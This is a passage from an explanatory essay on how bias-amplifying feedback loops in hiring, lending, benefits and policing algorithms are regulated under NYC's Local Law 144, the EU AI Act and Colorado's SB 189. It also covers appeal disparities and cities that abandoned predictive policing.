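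An employer that publishes nothing may therefore be breaking the law, using an exempt tool or using no tool at all, and an outsider cannot tell which. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. The published results are also an unreliable guide to the rest, because employers with poor results may be less likely to publish them. Suppose 100 employers use screening tools, and 40 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8 for some group. If ten of the other 60 employers publish their audits but only one of these 40 does, ten of the 11 public audits look good. The public then has a selective labels problem, because it sees only the results that employers chose to publish. In nearly all the audits that the student investigators found, the reported ratios were above 0.8, and *Null Compliance* suggests employers' discretion as a possible reason.

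Even an honest audit can miss a large disparity. For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and a small minority group averages a fifth of a standard deviation below the majority. About 42% of the minority and 50% of the majority score above the median, so the published audit would show only a ratio of 0.84. But if the employer interviews only people who score as high as the top 5% of the majority, about 3.3% of the minority get through, and the ratio is 0.65.

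### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In a December 2025 audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, DiNapoli called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's team found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

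Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work. Applicants often don't know when an AI tool has screened them, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that illegally fails to tell them is therefore less likely to face a complaint, so opacity weakens accountability even under a law intended to make AI screening more transparent.

The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost an employer almost $550,000. But if the chance of getting caught is one in 17, the expected fine is about $32,000, even assuming the city always charges the maximum, so an employer might well decide to put off the audit.

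Critics who see the audits as box-ticking can point to these weaknesses, and Gerchick and colleagues note that even some auditors say the audits do not fully evaluate a hiring tool. But the weaknesses seem fixable. The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses screening software and, if it claims an exemption, explain why. Failing to make the declaration would then be a violation that an inspector could find without knowing anything about the software. The rules could also require ratios calculated at the cut-off the employer actually uses.

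It would still be hard to tell whether the law reduces bias. Researchers could compare each tool's ratios from one annual audit to the next, but only for employers willing to keep publishing.

### What the EU's AI Act requires now

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, directly addresses amplification loops. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness or assesses their eligibility for public benefits. National authorities will enforce the duty and can impose large fines.

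The phrase "continue to learn" may not cover ordinary retraining. A vendor that refits its model once a year and sells the result as a new version could argue that its product does not learn after sale. Article 10 partly covers this case because it requires vendors to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs.

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The main parts relevant to amplification loops now stand as follows:

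| Provision | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on some predictions that a person will commit a crime (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Permission to use sensitive data to look for bias (Article 4a) | Late July 2026 | Yes |
| Duty to address feedback loops (Article 15) | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Disputable | Unclear |

The first date comes from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the date in December 2027. A vendor may be able to avoid the duty for longer. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, and it is not obvious that routine retraining counts. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.)

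Article 86 would have helped the Dutch parents. It gives people a right to a clear explanation, from the organisation using a high-risk system, of the part the system played in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a person made the final decision. As SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since its original date of 2 August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is postponed, so a bank could plausibly tell a customer that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. A court may have to settle the question.

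The permission in Article 4a removes a practical obstacle, because a vendor can't measure bias against an ethnic or religious group without knowing who belongs to it, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, extends a narrower permission to more vendors and to deployers. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. Organisations may use sensitive data only if other data won't suffice, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The deletion requirement suits a one-off repair better than a loop, where the bias can return after the next retraining. The permission for deployers and for vendors of other systems also doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

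### The ban on predicting individual crime

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A list like Chicago's would probably be illegal in the EU if an automated score alone put people on it. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Police could therefore keep some systems by involving an officer and citing evidence, but a caseworker's review did not prevent harm in the Dutch benefits case.

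The Act's ban covers predictions about people, so it would generally not apply to PredPol, which marks areas on a map. The law enforcement uses on the high-risk list also concern individuals, so the duty on feedback loops seems not to apply to patrol software either, even though its loop is the one researchers have studied most closely.

Zuiderveen Borgesius argues for sector-specific rules instead of general rules for all algorithms. Amplification loops are a good reason to agree with him. A rule for police could require departments to record whether an officer or a resident reported each incident, which would make the incident filter possible. A rule for lenders could require a small random sample of approvals. Article 15 requires "appropriate mitigation measures" from everyone and leaves vendors and regulators to work out what these are.

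### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but no company had to comply. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026. The state replaced the law in May.

Colorado's new law, SB 189, drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops annual impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). The law's duties do not begin until 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

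The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* deals mainly with opacity towards the person being judged. An organisation must tell people when software materially influences a decision about a job, loan, home, school place or public benefit. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must describe the software's role within 30 days. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, but cannot demand a correction to a prediction or score. For example, an applicant could correct a wrong salary figure but could not require the organisation to fix a model that underestimates people like her.

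The bill defines human review unusually well. Reviewers must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, have access to the main factors behind the output, and not simply default to that output. No one can confirm the last requirement from a single case, so an organisation would have to track how often reviewers overrule the software, which the bill does not clearly require. The bill also requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

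Colorado defines the tools its law covers much more broadly than New York City does. An employer that gives a software score one-third of the weight in a hiring decision would probably have to notify applicants in Colorado, because the score is more than a trivial factor. However, the law doesn't cover patrol software. It also excludes some fraud-prevention activities, which might exempt a model like the Dutch one. California's new rules start on the same day and are even narrower. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve anything.

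Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before he can sue. The bill gives his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. This is roughly 800 hours, or four investigations of 200 hours each. Thousands of employers and lenders in the state may use such software.

The bill's liability rule has drawn less notice but may do more for accountability. If a court finds unlawful discrimination under existing state law, the vendor and the deployer share liability according to their fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. Without this rule, a vendor with a strong market position could sell a biased tool and require its customers to cover any damages. But somebody still has to prove the discrimination, and the bill does not require anyone to record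 outcomes by group.

### What compliance costs

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues against Colorado's timetable on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general was still taking comments on draft rules in late October, two months before companies have to comply, and had not published an estimate of the rules' costs. He has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the promise is not binding. The Chamber wants at least another 12 months or, failing that, a formal grace period or staged deadlines.

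The complaint about timing is reasonable, because a small company may struggle to comply with rules it has had little time to read. On cost, the state has already removed the assessments and risk programmes, which Marmor and colleagues call two of the old law's most burdensome requirements, and further cuts would leave little except the notices.

Focusing on intentional violations would miss most amplification loops and many of the failures that hide them, such as a missing notice or a lost record. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

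### Who appeals

The right to contest a decision addresses weak accountability and can correct individual mistakes, but it may also widen the gap between groups. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 people in one group and 200 in another. If 20% of those refused in the first group appeal, compared with 5% in the second, and every appeal succeeds, 80 wrongful refusals remain in the first group and 190 in the second. The total has fallen, but the gap has grown from 100 to 110. If the organisation then retrains its model on the corrected cases, the training data will include twice as many corrections from the first group as from the second.

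These appeal rates are invented, but such differences are plausible. People who struggle with official forms, or whom officials already suspect of fraud, probably appeal less often. An organisation can check for these differences by recording appeals for each group. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would also find errors affecting people who never appeal.

Collective cases avoid some of these problems. In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down the rules behind SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil society groups had brought the case, so no claimant had to discover that SyRI had flagged her. The court did not need proof of bias either. It found the system too opaque for anyone to check, including for discrimination, and counted this against the government in holding that the law behind SyRI violated the right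 to private life. The government stopped using SyRI, but the ruling did not stop Dutch authorities from using other risk models.

### Cities that dropped predictive policing

In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Los Angeles dropped PredPol the same year. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that reviewed these decisions, notes that the Los Angeles police inspector general had found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Chicago had ended its heat list, which scored individuals, in 2019. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract police attention. The city's inspector general criticised the list because its scores were unreliable and people faced consequences for arrests that never led to a conviction.

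From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to pick out likely offenders, including children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies described instructions to put pressure on people until they moved away or sued. Four residents did sue, and in 2024 the office paid them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed never to run a similar programme. That is more than most people in these cases have obtained, but it came more than a decade after the programme began.

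Withdrawing a system ends its part in a loop, but whether that reduces bias depends on what replaces it. In the Los Angeles trial, the racial make-up of arrests was about the same with PredPol's maps as with human analysts' maps, so going back to analysts would probably have changed little, at least in the short run. The old arrest records also remain after a system is withdrawn, and analysts use them too.

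The R Street Institute therefore recommends keeping the more transparent methods, and favours risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features of a place, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Studies in several cities found less crime where police or other services acted on these forecasts. Anyone can see why the model has marked a street, which makes the forecast easier to question. Feedback can still distort the model, because analysts use past crime records to decide which features matter. If most of those records are drug arrests from one heavily patrolled district, the features of that district will look dangerous wherever they occur.

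### Going back to human judgement

Bans and strict rules can push organisations towards decisions that nobody measures. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that Local Law 144 had led some New York employers to avoid screening software, even though the city was barely enforcing it. An employer that goes back to having recruiters screen applicants no longer needs an audit. If the recruiters are more biased than the software was, the law has increased bias and removed the figures that would have revealed it.

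This objection is serious, as Amsterdam's return to its biased caseworkers shows. But some systems, such as Chicago's ineffective heat list and Pasco County's home-visit programme, are worth dropping even if human judgement is no fairer.

A better rule would apply to the decision, whether a person or software makes it. Large employers, for example, could be required to publish selection rates by group for each stage of hiring, and they couldn't avoid this by hiding or abandoning an algorithm. Recruiters would probably dislike the rule, and small employers would have too few applicants for the figures to mean much. Police already have much of the data. Departments that dropped PredPol still have arrest records by race and location, so researchers could compare how arrests changed afterward with how they changed over the same years in similar cities that kept such software, but no such study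 seems to have been published.
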